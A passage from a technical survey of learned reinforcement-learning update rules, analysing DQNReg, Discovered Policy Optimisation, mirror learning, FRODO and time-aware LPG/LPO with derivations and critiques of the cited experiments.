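| Double DQN | 734.7 | 68.1 | 91.6 | 44,127 |
| PPO | 2,097.5 | 40.1 | 94.6 | 35,466 |
| DQNReg | 2,390.4 | 80.5 | 100.0 | 65,516 |

The grid-world results are better evidence than the Atari comparison because all the methods ran with the same settings in the grid worlds. In the Atari comparison, the baseline scores come from earlier papers rather than from new runs under the same conditions, each DQNReg score comes from the best snapshot during training, and four games are a small sample.

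The search does not reliably end in a readable formula. Four of ten repetitions of the DQNReg search reached the top training score. Two of those found DQNReg, and the other two found formulas that Co-Reyes and colleagues describe as less interpretable.

### The authors' explanation: lower Q-values

Co-Reyes and colleagues interpret both losses as ways to keep Q-values low. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Co-Reyes and Miao (2021) call DQNReg's extra term a soft constraint because it always applies. They compare DQNClipped to constrained optimisation because it acts only when the Q-values are too high.

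They tested this by tracking each agent's estimate for one action in the initial state and comparing it with the true optimal value, computed from a hand-designed policy. DQN often overestimated. Double DQN underestimated for a time and then converged to the true value. Its underestimation fits a 2010 proof, cited in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021), that double Q-learning slightly underestimates under suitable assumptions. DQNClipped behaved like double DQN but started somewhat lower. DQNReg's estimate fell far below the true value and stayed there.

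They also counted how often each part of DQNClipped applied. Ordinary squared error applied in about 95 per cent of cases over most of training. The part that lowers Q directly was more common early on and then became rarer. They took this to mean that the constraint acts while overestimation is a problem and becomes unnecessary later.

These measurements show that the losses lower the value estimates, but not that this is why agents perform better. They cover only one action per environment, so they can't show whether the ranking of actions improved. In conference slides, Co-Reyes and colleagues also describe DQNReg as a form of entropy regularisation that prevents overfitting. The formula gives this reading little support, since it has no entropy term and only lowers the values of actions in the agent's stored experience.

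### Where the two losses settle

The derivation below is original here and not taken from Co-Reyes and colleagues. With Y held constant, the slope of DQNReg with respect to Q(s, a) is 0.1 + 2(Q(s, a) − Y), which is zero at Q(s, a) = Y − 0.05. The whole loss can also be rewritten by completing the square:

0.1 · Q + (Q − Y)² = (Q − (Y − 0.05))² + 0.1 · Y − 0.0025.

The last two terms don't contain Q and so have no effect on learning. What remains is the ordinary squared error with the target

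Y − 0.05 = (R − 0.05) + γ · max Q_targ(s′, a′).

DQNReg is therefore Q-learning with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. If an agent stores its values in a table, the standard theory of Q-learning applies, so its estimates converge to the correct values for the task with these reduced rewards.

In a continuing task, which never ends, every value falls by 0.05 + 0.05γ + 0.05γ² + …, or 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and 5 at γ = 0.99. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) give the general form in *Reward Centering*, where adding a constant c to every reward shifts every value by c/(1 − γ). Since all values fall equally, the ranking of actions stays the same. A table-based DQNReg agent therefore ends with the same best actions as a Q-learning agent, so any benefit has to come during learning.

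When episodes differ in length, the reduction in value depends on the number of steps remaining, n, and equals 0.05(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the tenth step from now usually has a value of 0.91, but under DQNReg it has a value of 0.44. Because the reduction grows with the number of steps, it can change which action is best. For example, if one action ends the episode at once with a reward of 0.5 and another leads to a reward of 1 on the twentieth step, Q-learning values them at 0.50 and 0.83, so waiting is better. DQNReg values them at 0.45 and −0.08, so the smaller, immediate reward is better. The reduction is harmless on CartPole, because the reward of 1 for each step with the pole upright becomes 0.95, and keeping the pole upright still has a higher value than letting it fall.

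This explains why DQNReg's measured estimates never reached the true value. The agents were learning the values of a slightly different task, so the estimates would have been too low even with perfect learning.

DQNClipped has a different minimum, at the target Y itself, which is consistent with its convergence to the true values. If Q(s, a) is below a fixed Y, the loss reduces to the squared error, and minimizing it raises Q(s, a). If Q(s, a) is above Y, minimizing the loss lowers Q(s, a), whichever term each of the two maxima selects. The description of the constraint also needs correcting. The first maximum selects Q(s, a) when δ > δ², that is, when δ is between 0 and 1. If the estimate exceeds its target by more than 1, that term returns to the squared error, so the special treatment applies to small overestimates, not large ones.

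The constraint can matter even when it rarely applies. Suppose it applies to 5 per cent of samples, with a slope of 1, and that Q(s, a) lies below its target in the other 95 per cent. The gradients from the two groups cancel when the average shortfall in the second group is about 0.026. A small share of samples that push the estimate down strongly can therefore keep it slightly below most of its targets.

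### What the algebra leaves to experiment

DQNReg is also equivalent to subtracting 0.05 from every reward when the learner is a neural network, because the two losses have identical gradients for every weight. The table-based analysis cannot show how this subtraction affects learning in a network with imperfect estimates. Naik and colleagues found that shifting all the rewards by a constant made standard methods learn much worse in continuing tasks, even though the best policy stayed the same.

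One possible benefit is exploration. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) argues that subtracting a constant from the rewards acts like starting with value estimates that are too high. In a grid world with no reward before the goal, the estimated value of each action the agent tries falls below zero, while untried actions stay near zero and so look better. An ordinary Q-learning agent cannot distinguish tried from untried actions by their values until it first reaches the goal. DQN with 0.5 subtracted from each reward outperformed plain DQN on a mountain-car task and four MiniGrid tasks, the same kinds of task on which DQNReg did well. But it is uncertain how much of the effect remains with DQNReg, because its equivalent penalty is only 0.05 and, in a neural network, each update also changes the values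 of untried actions.

The penalty also widens the gaps between the values of good and bad actions. At γ = 0.99, being nine steps from a reward of 1 instead of ten normally raises the value by 0.009, a difference that small network errors can easily reverse. DQNReg increases this difference to 0.055.

The overestimation account is less convincing. Subtracting 0.05 from both estimates in the two-action example doesn't change their errors, so the larger one still exceeds the true maximum by 1/3 on average. DQNReg offsets this bias by lowering all values in a continuing task equally. Van Hasselt and colleagues had noted that a uniform error doesn't affect the ranking of actions.

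The scores that Co-Reyes and colleagues published for other losses from the same search help compare these accounts. Each score is the sum of normalised returns on four environments. Plain δ² scored 2.28, DQNReg 3.907, the version with 0.2 · Q 3.905 and the version with 1 · Q only 2.8. Three other formulas that simplify to DQNReg scored 3.902 to 3.904, so the difference between weights of 0.1 and 0.2 is within the noise. The duplicate check missed these formulas because it compared outputs, and they differed from DQNReg in terms that have no gradient. The low score for 1 · Q makes sense if the term acts as a penalty of 0.5 per step. One training task ends with a reward of −1 if the agent hits a moving obstacle. At γ = 0.99, an agent six steps from the goal would value an immediate collision at −1.5 and reaching the goal at about −2, so it would learn to crash. However, only the total score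 is public, and the loss may have failed on another task.

Another formula, δ² − (0.1 · Q − Y)², scored 3.898. Its minimum is at 10/11 of Y, so it shrinks each target by one eleventh instead of subtracting a constant. When the target is zero, it gives no downward push, so it doesn't produce the optimism that Sun and colleagues describe. It still widens the gap in the nine-or-ten-step example, to 0.039, and makes errors fade faster as bootstrapping passes them back. Its score suggests that optimistic exploration isn't needed for good results on these training tasks, though it may still matter on the harder grid worlds used for testing.

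Co-Reyes and colleagues proposed tuning the coefficient 0.1 for each environment. Because that coefficient amounts to a penalty of 0.05 per step, a user can compare it with the size of the rewards. The penalty is noticeable beside a reward of 1 and negligible beside a reward of 100. It is also a reason to avoid DQNReg in environments where the agent can end an episode early. No comparable calculation was available for LPG's network. Co-Reyes and colleagues do not report the two experiments needed to find out which effect makes DQNReg work. One would train agents whose estimates start high but whose rewards are unchanged, which keeps the optimism and removes the penalty. The other would train agents that combine DQNReg with double DQN's target.

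## Discovered Policy Optimisation (2022): from a learned network to a two-line formula

The search that produced DQNReg could build only formulas, so its result was readable from the start. LPG's update rule is a recurrent network, and nobody has replaced it with a formula. In 2022, Lu and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They trained a small neural network that depends on two quantities, plotted it, and wrote a formula that reproduces the main features of the plot. They called the learned algorithm Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO) and the version with the formula Discovered Policy Optimisation. Agents trained with the formula did as well as agents trained with the network, and on most tasks better than agents trained with PPO. The reason for this performance is less clear, because the team did not test the parts of the formula separately.

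### Mirror learning

The theory behind LPO comes from *Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022). At each update, a mirror-learning agent picks the new policy π that maximises

E[ A(s, a) ] − D(π | s),

averaged over states. The expectation is over actions drawn from π, and A is the advantage under the old policy. D is the drift function, a penalty on moving away from the old policy. The designer can also confine the search to a neighbourhood of the old policy, for example by limiting the number and size of the gradient steps.

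A drift function must never be negative, and both its value and its slope must be zero when the new policy is the same as the old one. It doesn't have to be convex, or smooth anywhere else, so a huge range of functions qualifies.

The first condition makes each update safe. Keeping the old policy scores zero, because its average advantage over itself and its drift are both zero. The maximising policy must therefore score at least zero, so its average advantage is at least as large as its penalty and cannot be negative. Kuba and colleagues prove that this holds in every state, so the return does not fall.

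The second condition prevents the agent from getting stuck. Suppose the penalty for each sampled action were 0.5 · |r − 1|, where r is the probability ratio. Raising r from 1 to 1.1 for an action with advantage 0.3 would gain 0.03 but incur a penalty of 0.05, so the agent would keep a policy that it could improve. If the slope of the penalty is zero at r = 1, the gain from a small enough change always exceeds the penalty. With both conditions in place, the return converges to the optimum.

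PPO fits this template. The average advantage under the new policy equals the average of r · A over actions from the old one, so PPO's drift is whatever its clipped objective takes away from r · A:

max( 0, (r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)) · A ).

For A = 1, r = 1.5 and ε = 0.2, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces 1.5 to 1.2, as in the earlier clipping example. The penalty is zero inside the clipping interval, so PPO meets both conditions. Researchers had previously justified PPO as a rough approximation of trust-region methods, which limit the distance between successive policies, although PPO doesn't enforce such a limit. Mirror learning gives PPO a guarantee of its own. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) applies the mirror learning framework to PPO and two of its descendants for training language models, GRPO and DAPO.

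The guarantee does not help in choosing among valid drift functions. With exact advantages and exact maximisation, an agent with zero drift switches immediately to the action with the highest advantage in every state. This is classical policy iteration, which needs no penalty. Kuba and colleagues tried four drift functions, including zero, on three tiny problems with one run each. All of them reached the optimal return, and the choice made no significant difference except in a one-step game, which zero drift can solve in a single update. The theorem also gives a minimum improvement per update, but that minimum is proportional to the drift, so it is zero for zero drift, even though zero drift takes the largest steps.

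A drift function therefore helps with problems that the theorem assumes do not exist. Mirror learning assumes exact maximisation and, as *SeeUPO* (2026) notes, accurate estimates of values or advantages, but real agents have only noisy estimates.

Kuba and colleagues use the theorem, which can separate valid rules from invalid ones, to explain why an early variant of PPO failed. That variant penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies and multiplied or divided the penalty's weight, typically by 1.5, whenever an update was too large or too small. The jumps in weight make the penalty discontinuous, so it isn't a valid drift. A later version with a fixed weight is valid and performed well. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single pair of algorithms, and the jumps could harm training in other ways.

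### Training a valid drift function

Lu and colleagues replaced PPO's penalty with a learned function f(r, A), averaged over the sampled actions. The network that computes f has one hidden layer of 128 units and eight inputs: (1 − r), (1 − r)², log r, (log r)², and each of these four multiplied by A. The advantages are normalised within each batch, so A = 1 means roughly one standard deviation better than the batch average. With this normalisation, neither r nor A depends on the size of a task's rewards.

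The architecture enforces the conditions on a drift function. All eight inputs are zero at r = 1, and the network has no bias terms, so its raw output there is also zero. A last step subtracts 10⁻⁶ and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is therefore never negative, and at r = 1 both its value and its slope are zero because the ReLU's input is −10⁻⁶.

That flat part can be very narrow. If the raw output rises with a slope of 0.5 as r moves away from 1, the penalty begins once r has changed by two millionths, then grows like the 0.5 · |r − 1| penalty that can leave an agent stuck. The network therefore meets the second condition formally but can behave in practice as if it didn't.

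To make the search easier, the team added PPO's penalty to the network's raw output before the final ReLU. The search then starts near PPO. A network that outputs zero gives PPO almost exactly, so the search could have kept PPO's penalty if no better one existed.

The outer loop used evolution strategies, and its only training task was Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator Brax. Each of the 672 generations trained 32 agents for 30 million steps, making about 21,500 complete training runs in total. The search took only two days on four GPUs because the team's code trained many agents in parallel on each one. Performance was still rising when the search ended.

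A second network, LPO-Zero, started without PPO's penalty and was trained on several Brax tasks. The paper's main text reports five tasks and two hidden layers, but its appendix reports four tasks and one layer. Training used much more hardware than LPO's, with 350 workers that each had one accelerator, but completed only about 400 updates in two days. LPO-Zero rediscovered clipping at a particular ratio, though only for actions with negative advantages, and its agents did much worse than LPO's. The team thought it might need far more training. Both networks are valid drift functions with the same theoretical guarantee, so the theorem cannot explain the gap in performance.

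### Reading the network from a plot

Because f depends on only r and A, one plot can show it over the whole relevant range. Lu and colleagues computed the derivative of r · A − f(r, A) with respect to r on a grid of values and drew it as a heat map. The update raises the action's probability where the derivative is positive and lowers it where the derivative is negative. Lu and colleagues drew the same map for PPO and looked for differences.

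Two features appeared consistently, including in drift networks that the team trained on other Brax tasks. The first concerns bad actions that the policy has already made less likely (A < 0 and r < 1). PPO stops lowering their probability at r = 1 − ε. Below roughly the same ratio, LPO's derivative is positive, so the update raises the probability again. Lu and colleagues call this rollback, after a similar mechanism in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019).

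Wang and colleagues had introduced rollback to keep the new policy close to the old one, because clipping fails to do so. With a clipping limit of 1.2, they measured probability ratios above 4 on almost all their benchmark tasks. Across tasks, the gradient of the whole batch pushed ratios already past the limit further out in 25 to 45 per cent of cases. Lu and colleagues instead interpret rollback as optimism about actions that have done badly so far, because the agent keeps trying them at a moderate rate. In Brax, an action is a set of continuous motor commands and the agent never takes exactly the same one twice, so rollback keeps some probability in the region around a bad action.

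The second feature concerns good actions that the policy has already made more likely (A > 0 and r > 1). PPO abruptly removes the incentive to raise their probability further at r = 1 + ε. LPO keeps the incentive past that point but gradually weakens it, and removes it for the most extreme advantages. The team calls this cautious optimism and suggests that the caution is useful because very large advantage estimates may be errors of the value network.

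Together these features make LPO asymmetric, whereas PPO clips symmetrically. Lu and colleagues argue that this reflects a real asymmetry in reinforcement learning. They write that raising the probability of a good action may help the agent explore something new or may strengthen an action that already dominates, while lowering the probability of a bad action always discourages exploration of that action and strengthens a dominant one. The second claim is too strong, because the bad action may itself be the dominant one. If the policy takes an inferior action 90 per cent of the time, that action has a negative advantage, and lowering its probability spreads the policy out.

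The plots also showed sharp spikes near r = 1 for good actions that had become less likely and bad actions that had become more likely. Lu and colleagues judged these to be mostly artefacts of the network's design, since adding them to the formula did not improve performance. The narrow flat part at r = 1 makes such sudden changes possible, but it can't fully explain them, because LPO-Zero has the same final step and no spikes. A more direct test would have been to remove the spikes from the network and train new agents with the modified network.

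### The two-line formula in numbers

The formula contains the two main features and nothing else:

f(r, A) = max( 0, (r − 1)A − α · tanh((r − 1)A/α) ) if A ≥ 0,

f(r, A) = max( 0, log(r)A − β · tanh(log(r)A/β) ) if A < 0,

with α = 2 and β = 0.6. The function tanh is close to its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Each penalty is therefore almost nothing for small changes and then grows steadily. If the ratio has moved against the advantage, the first term inside the maximum is negative and the penalty is zero, just as in PPO.

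The push on an action is the derivative of r · A − f(r, A) with respect to r. For a good action with r > 1 it is

A · sech²((r − 1)A/2),

where sech² is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at zero. For a bad action with r < 1 it is

A − (A/r) · tanh²(log(r)A/0.6).

For a bad action with A = −1 whose probability has halved (r = 0.5), log(r)A = 0.693, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.155. The squared tanh of 1.155 is 0.672, and dividing by r gives 1.343. The push is −1 + 1.343 = +0.34, so the update raises the action's probability again. The table compares further values with PPO's.

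| Advantage A | Ratio r | Push in PPO (ε = 0.2) | Push in Discovered Policy Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |
| −4 | 0.7 | 0 | +1.52 |

At r = 1.1 the better of the two good actions gets almost four times the push of the other, but at r = 2 it gets only about a third as much. The two curves cross near r = 1.69. Lu and colleagues saw the same crossing in the network's plot and note that the formula reproduces it. Adding up the push from r = 1 onwards gives 2 · tanh((r − 1)A/2), so an agent can gain at most 2 by making a good action more likely, however large the action's advantage. In PPO the corresponding limit is 0.2 · A, which grows with the advantage and with any error in it.

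For bad actions, the push changes sign where tanh²(log(r)A/0.6) equals r. This turning point is at about r = 0.41 for A = −0.5, 0.56 for A = −1, 0.70 for A = −2 and 0.80 for A = −4. In a single update, the formula therefore favours a larger cut in the probability of a slightly bad action than of a very bad one. This is counterintuitive but consistent with the treatment of good actions, where the formula also discounts extreme advantages most. The penalty grows without limit as r approaches zero, so a single update cannot improve the objective by removing an action altogether.

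With these turning points, the formula's rollback protects bad actions better than clipping only when PPO overshoots its limit, as Wang and colleagues found it often does. The ratio compares the new policy with the latest old one, so the limit resets at every update. If an action keeps an advantage of −1 for five updates and each update stops at the turning point, the action's probability falls to about 5 per cent of its original value. Stopping at PPO's limit of 0.8 each time would leave 33 per cent.

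Part of the formula also appears in a later hand-designed method. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes SAPO, which trains language models with a smooth gate in place of clipping. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the gate as (4/τ) · σ(τ(r − 1)), where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is an adjustable temperature. The gate's slope is sech²(τ(r − 1)/2), so for a good action that has become more likely, SAPO's push equals that of Discovered Policy Optimisation if τ equals the advantage. SAPO instead uses one fixed temperature for all positive advantages and another for negative ones, because lowering one word's probability raises those of many irrelevant words and can make training unstable. Its push on bad actions fades but never reverses, so it doesn't support rollback. It does give cautious optimism some support from a separate line of work, since *Soft Adaptive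 Policy Optimization* credits smooth gating to a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues.

### Results on Brax and MinAtar

Lu and colleagues compared PPO, LPO and Discovered Policy Optimisation on eight Brax tasks, with ten random seeds each. The tasks included controlling four moving robots (an ant, a humanoid, a walker and a cheetah) and several reaching and grasping problems. Both new methods beat PPO on most tasks and varied less from run to run. Discovered Policy Optimisation's formula matched the performance of LPO's learned network.

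If anything, the comparison favoured PPO. All three methods ran in the same code, with the settings that Brax's developers had chosen for PPO, and the team did not retune them. They also added advantage normalisation to the PPO baseline because they found that it helped on most tasks. The settings differ between tasks, for example in how often an agent reuses each batch, so outside Ant, LPO was tested with new settings as well as new robots.

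The team then tested the methods on four MinAtar games, again with ten seeds. They tuned PPO's settings for these games and used the same ones for the other two methods. Video game buttons are very different from motor commands, but r and the normalised advantage mean the same thing in both settings. The paper presents the results as learning curves. In a prize entry, Lu and colleagues state that their method significantly outperforms PPO on both the games and the robots. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, a 2025 comparison of search methods, reuses the LPO setup.

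The prize entry also suggests that Discovered Policy Optimisation or a later version could plausibly become the next standard algorithm, even for training systems like GPT-4. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) lists PPO, GRPO and DAPO as examples of modern algorithms for that purpose, and all three still use clipping.

### Which part of the formula helps

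The formula worked well as a surrogate for LPO, even on tasks that weren't used in the search. Lu and colleagues also write that rollback and cautious optimism contribute most to LPO's performance, but their experiments don't separate the effects of the two. In the paper's ablations, the team retrained the network with different sets of inputs, for 208 generations instead of 672, and found that several sets worked well. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the particular eight inputs, but it doesn't show how much either feature contributes.

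The missing experiment would be easy to run because the formula has one line for each sign of the advantage. One group of agents would use the first line for good actions and PPO's clipping for bad ones, and another would use PPO's clipping for good actions and the second line for bad ones. If one group did as well as agents with the full formula, the line it replaced with clipping would be unnecessary. The paper also gives no procedure for choosing α and β, so it is unknown how much the results depend on them.

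Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the two features help the agent explore by keeping the policy spread out. They write that LPO has "implicitly discovered entropy maximisation". Their evidence is a plot of policy entropy during training on Ant with ten seeds. Entropy declined under all three methods but stayed significantly higher under LPO and Discovered Policy Optimisation than under PPO. LPO was evolved on Ant, and the paper has no such plot for the other tasks.

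The formula doesn't guarantee higher entropy than PPO. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and their advantages are 1 and −1. PPO raises the probability of the better action to 0.60, where the two probability ratios reach 1.2 and 0.8. The gradient then vanishes, and every probability from 0.60 to 1 gives the same objective value. Discovered Policy Optimisation's objective has a single maximum, at about 0.79. If each agent stops where its gradient first reaches zero, policy entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 under PPO and to 0.51 under Discovered Policy Optimisation.

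The comparison reverses if the policy overshoots. Suppose updates from other states raise the better action's probability to 0.95. PPO's objective is flat there, so it does not bring the policy back. Under the formula, the worse action has a ratio of 0.1 and a push of about +9, compared with a push of 0.82 on the better action, so the policy moves back towards 0.79. Another possible explanation of the entropy plot, then, is that the formula helps by correcting overshooting, and higher entropy is a side effect of more accurate updates rather than the source of the gain. The high ratios Wang and colleagues found make this plausible, but they measured PPO in a different setup, and Lu and colleagues report no ratios for their agents.

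Later work on language models supports the link between clipping and entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that limiting how far probabilities can fall raises policy entropy, while limiting how far they can rise lowers it. Cautious optimism relaxes the upper limit, and rollback strengthens the lower one once the ratio has fallen far enough, so both should raise entropy. The upper limit matters most for rare actions. With a clipping limit of 1.2, PPO stops raising the probability of an action that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that soft gates prevented the decline in entropy seen in its experiments with GRPO, which uses hard clipping. These gates gradually shrink the update without reversing it, so rollback may not be necessary for higher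 entropy.

None of this shows that higher entropy caused the better returns. One test would be to train PPO agents with an entropy bonus adjusted so that their entropy follows the same curve as LPO's. If their returns matched LPO's, entropy would be a sufficient explanation; otherwise, something else in the formula would have to account for the difference. Lu and colleagues don't report such a comparison. High entropy may also be useful for only part of training, since LPO learned to reduce it later on when Jackson and colleagues gave a version of it access to the elapsed training time.

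Lu and colleagues warn that their method could overfit to details of the code used for the search. LPO evolved inside Brax's version of PPO, which was designed to run quickly rather than to learn from as little experience as possible. The success with other settings and on MinAtar is some evidence against overfitting, but the number of updates per batch remains a concern. When an agent starts on a new batch, r is 1 for every sample, and every valid drift function has zero slope there. The first gradient step is therefore the same for PPO, LPO and the formula, and differences can arise only in later steps on the same batch. During the search on Ant, the agent took 128 gradient steps per batch, in four passes over 32 smaller portions, so the drift function could influence 127 of them. If an implementation took only one step per batch, replacing PPO's clipping with LPO or the formula would change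 nothing.

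## Learned objectives that change during training

Discovered Policy Optimisation uses the same formula throughout training, and LPG and LPO stay fixed once their searches end, but the best way to learn can depend on how much training remains. Suppose an agent must settle on one of two actions, and only its final choice counts. The actions' average rewards differ by 0.1, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the action with the higher observed average, it chooses the better one about 76 per cent of the time after trying each 100 times, and 99 per cent of the time after trying each 1,000 times. A fixed rule that settles after 200 tries in total therefore wastes most of the training when 2,000 tries are available. If the rule settles after 2,000 tries but only 200 are available, the agent is still choosing at random when training ends.

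Hand-designed algorithms use schedules to change their updates during training, such as a learning rate that shrinks over time. For learned rules, Xu and colleagues (2020) let the meta-parameters keep changing while the agent trained. Jackson and colleagues (2024) instead kept the finished rule fixed and gave it an input for how far training had progressed.

### FRODO: a target learned within one lifetime

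Xu and colleagues call their method FRODO, for Flexible Reinforcement Objective Discovered Online. LPG's search trains many agents and ends with a finished rule. FRODO has one agent, one task and a neural network, the meta-network, that learns alongside the agent. For the main experiments the meta-network is an LSTM that processes a stretch of experience in reverse, as in LPG, and outputs a target g for the value of each state. In the version for Atari, the agent's parameters move in the direction

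Δθ ∝ (g − V(s)) · ∇ log π(a|s) + c₁ · (g − V(s)) · ∇V(s) + c₂ · ∇H(π).

The first term updates the policy using g − V(s) as the advantage, the second moves the value estimate towards g, and the third is an entropy bonus. Apart from g, this is the ordinary A2C update.

After five such updates, the outer loop computes an outer loss on a fresh batch. The gradient of this loss has the same three terms, but with a hand-written return G in place of g. The outer loop differentiates the loss back through the five updates and adjusts the meta-network. Training then continues with the same agent, and because there is only one and it never restarts, a bad rule can ruin it. For this reason, the team had expected a learned target to be safer than a learned loss, and the version that learned the whole loss did poorly on all eight Atari games used to test it.

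The Atari agents also needed a consistency term, which the outer loss adds for the meta-network:

c · ( R + γ · g(s′) − g(s) )²,

where R + γ · g(s′) counts as a constant. If R = 0, γ = 0.9 and the next state's target is 1.0, a target of 0.9 costs nothing, while a target of 1.5 costs 0.036 at c = 0.1. With c = 0.1, agents learned much faster and scored higher than with no such term, but c = 1 made them significantly worse. Discounted returns obey the same recursion, so the best results came from a search that people had steered towards a familiar kind of target.

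### What FRODO's target did

Xu and colleagues used two toy problems to test whether the meta-network could solve known difficulties. In Catch, an agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a small grid to meet a falling pellet, and the only reward is 1 for a catch or −1 for a miss. The inner loop used stretches of only three steps, while the outer loss used the full return. The meta-network received the rewards, the discounts and the values of the next states, V(s′). In ten runs, FRODO passed the best score possible with three steps of look-ahead and reached the maximum average return of 1. This is better evidence of bootstrapping than the maps of LPG's predictions, because a reward more than three steps away could affect the update only through V(s′).

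In the second problem, an agent moves at random along five states and only has to predict its return. The reward is 1 for leaving on the right and either 0 or −1 for leaving on the left. The left reward switches every 960 steps, which moves the correct undiscounted value of the middle state between 0.5 and 0. FRODO's predictions had a lower average error than TD(λ)'s at all six settings of λ, and its error rose much less at the switches. It is unclear how FRODO adapted so fast. In the published code for this problem, the meta-network also receives the agent's observations, an input that the written description omits. The meta-network could therefore have learned a separate target for each of the five states instead of a general way to cope with change.

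In the Atari test, the team trained a separate agent and meta-network on each of 57 games for 16 billion frames. The outer loss used V-trace, a hand-written target that corrects for the lag between the copies of an agent that gather experience and the copy that learns from it. The baseline, IMPALA, trained the same kind of agent directly on V-trace with the same settings. FRODO's median score rose more slowly than IMPALA's at first, but later overtook it and finished significantly higher.

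To see what the meta-network had learned, Xu and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the learned target g and the V-trace target in eight games. The difference changed over training in a different way in each game and stayed small only in Pong, perhaps because Pong needs nothing more complex than V-trace. This measurement doesn't show whether g was above or below V-trace, or in which states. A squared difference also grows with the size of the returns, so it is hard to compare across games or between early and late training.

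A large difference may mean only that the learned target has the same effect as a larger learning rate, rather than that it contains a new idea. Suppose V(s) = 0.5, the true return is 1.0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Five updates towards a target of 1.0 bring the estimate only to about 0.70, while five towards a target of 1.72 bring it to 1.0. The outer loss is computed after the five updates, so it is lower with the second target. Xu and colleagues don't discuss this effect, though it follows from their equations when nothing else constrains the target. It could account for some of FRODO's advantage on the five-state problem, where the TD(λ) baselines all used a learning rate of 0.1. Tuning that rate for the baselines would have tested this explanation. On Atari, the consistency term works against overshooting but doesn't rule it out.

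### Adding a clock to LPG and LPO

The published version of FRODO has no input for elapsed training, so its target adapts mainly through changes in the meta-network's weights. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) examines the simpler case of meta-gradients adjusting the settings of a known algorithm. Extra inputs describing the situation almost always improved performance over the agent's lifetime. Without them, meta-gradients had no large, consistent advantage over fixed schedules as the environment changed faster.

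Jackson and colleagues made LPG and LPO time-aware by adding inputs based on n, the number of environment steps the agent has taken, and N, its total step budget. Time-aware LPG receives n/N and log N along with the usual LPG inputs. Time-aware LPO receives the usual eight LPO inputs and a copy of each multiplied by n/N. It doesn't receive log N because the team trained it with a single budget.

The multiplication keeps LPO's theory intact. All sixteen inputs are zero when the probability ratio r is 1, so the learned penalty remains a valid drift function throughout training. It also limits how the rule can change. If a hidden unit has weights w on the original inputs x and weights u on the copies, it computes

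w · x + (n/N) · u · x = (w + (n/N) · u) · x.

At any point in training, time-aware LPO is therefore an ordinary LPO network whose first-layer weights have moved a fraction n/N of the way from w to w + u.

### Why the search method mattered

Jackson and colleagues replaced LPG's meta-gradients, which were computed over five agent updates, with evolution strategies, which score an update rule by the agent's return at the end of its lifetime. They tested each random perturbation and its negative on the same grid world and recorded only which of the two did better, so that grid worlds with larger rewards did not count more.

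They also trained time-aware LPG with the original meta-gradients. Its agents ended with lower returns at every budget. The size of their updates varied with n/N, but in nearly the same way for every budget, so the rule did not consistently use the information about length.

The team's explanation is that a five-update window is too short. Exploration early in training may lower the return five updates later and raise it only after hundreds more. A meta-gradient that stops at the fifth update includes the drop but not the later gain, whatever inputs the rule has. The same limit applies to FRODO, whose meta-gradient also covers five updates. Its target can respond to the agent's current situation, but the search does not reward exploration that raises the return only after those five updates.

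This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed more than the length of the window. Evolution strategies also avoid the unstable gradients early in the search, and ranking the pairs evens out differences between tasks. Either could have raised returns for reasons unrelated to time. Running meta-gradients with windows of 5, 20 and 50 updates would separate these effects, but Jackson and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

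### Unseen tasks and budgets

Time-aware LPG had a higher final return than LPG at every budget tested, both on grid worlds it had not trained on and on MiniGrid tasks. On one task with sparse rewards, it reached its maximum in an eighth of the steps LPG needed. On a task with dense rewards, it kept improving after LPG had levelled off. Agents with long budgets usually had lower returns than agents with short budgets at the same point in training, but ended higher. This is consistent with the rule trading early performance for a better final policy.

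Jackson and colleagues also compared time-aware LPG with LPG using a tuned, hand-written learning-rate schedule. The schedule made no significant difference to LPG's performance, and time-aware LPG outperformed LPG with the schedule at every budget. They conclude that a static objective combined with a heuristic schedule is insufficient. Testing one kind of schedule provides only weak evidence for such a general claim, because a learning rate scales the whole update, whereas a scheduled entropy bonus would act directly on exploration. They also cite earlier work on shrinking PPO's clipping range over time, but they don't report comparing that method with time-aware LPO.

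The team trained time-aware LPO only on MinAtar's Space Invaders, with a budget of 10 million steps, then used it on other MinAtar games and on Brax robots, where the budget was 50 million steps and many other settings differed. It significantly outperformed LPO and PPO on a wide range of these tasks, with three random seeds per task. It often overtook PPO only towards the end of training, which the team interprets as a sign that PPO had converged too early.

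Giving a learned loss the elapsed fraction of training as an input does not always improve it. In *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) evolved losses with and without this input to train simulated robots from ranked pairs of trajectories. On a hopper with data of mixed quality, agents reached an average return of 1,099 with the fixed loss and 2,032 with the time-aware one. On an ant that had to stop using one leg, the returns were 3,473 and 3,903. When the ant's data were also of mixed quality, the fixed loss scored higher, 3,485 to 3,251, but the difference was within the noise. The time-aware form includes every fixed loss as a special case, so any real drop in performance would come from the search rather than the form of the loss.

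### From optimism to pessimism

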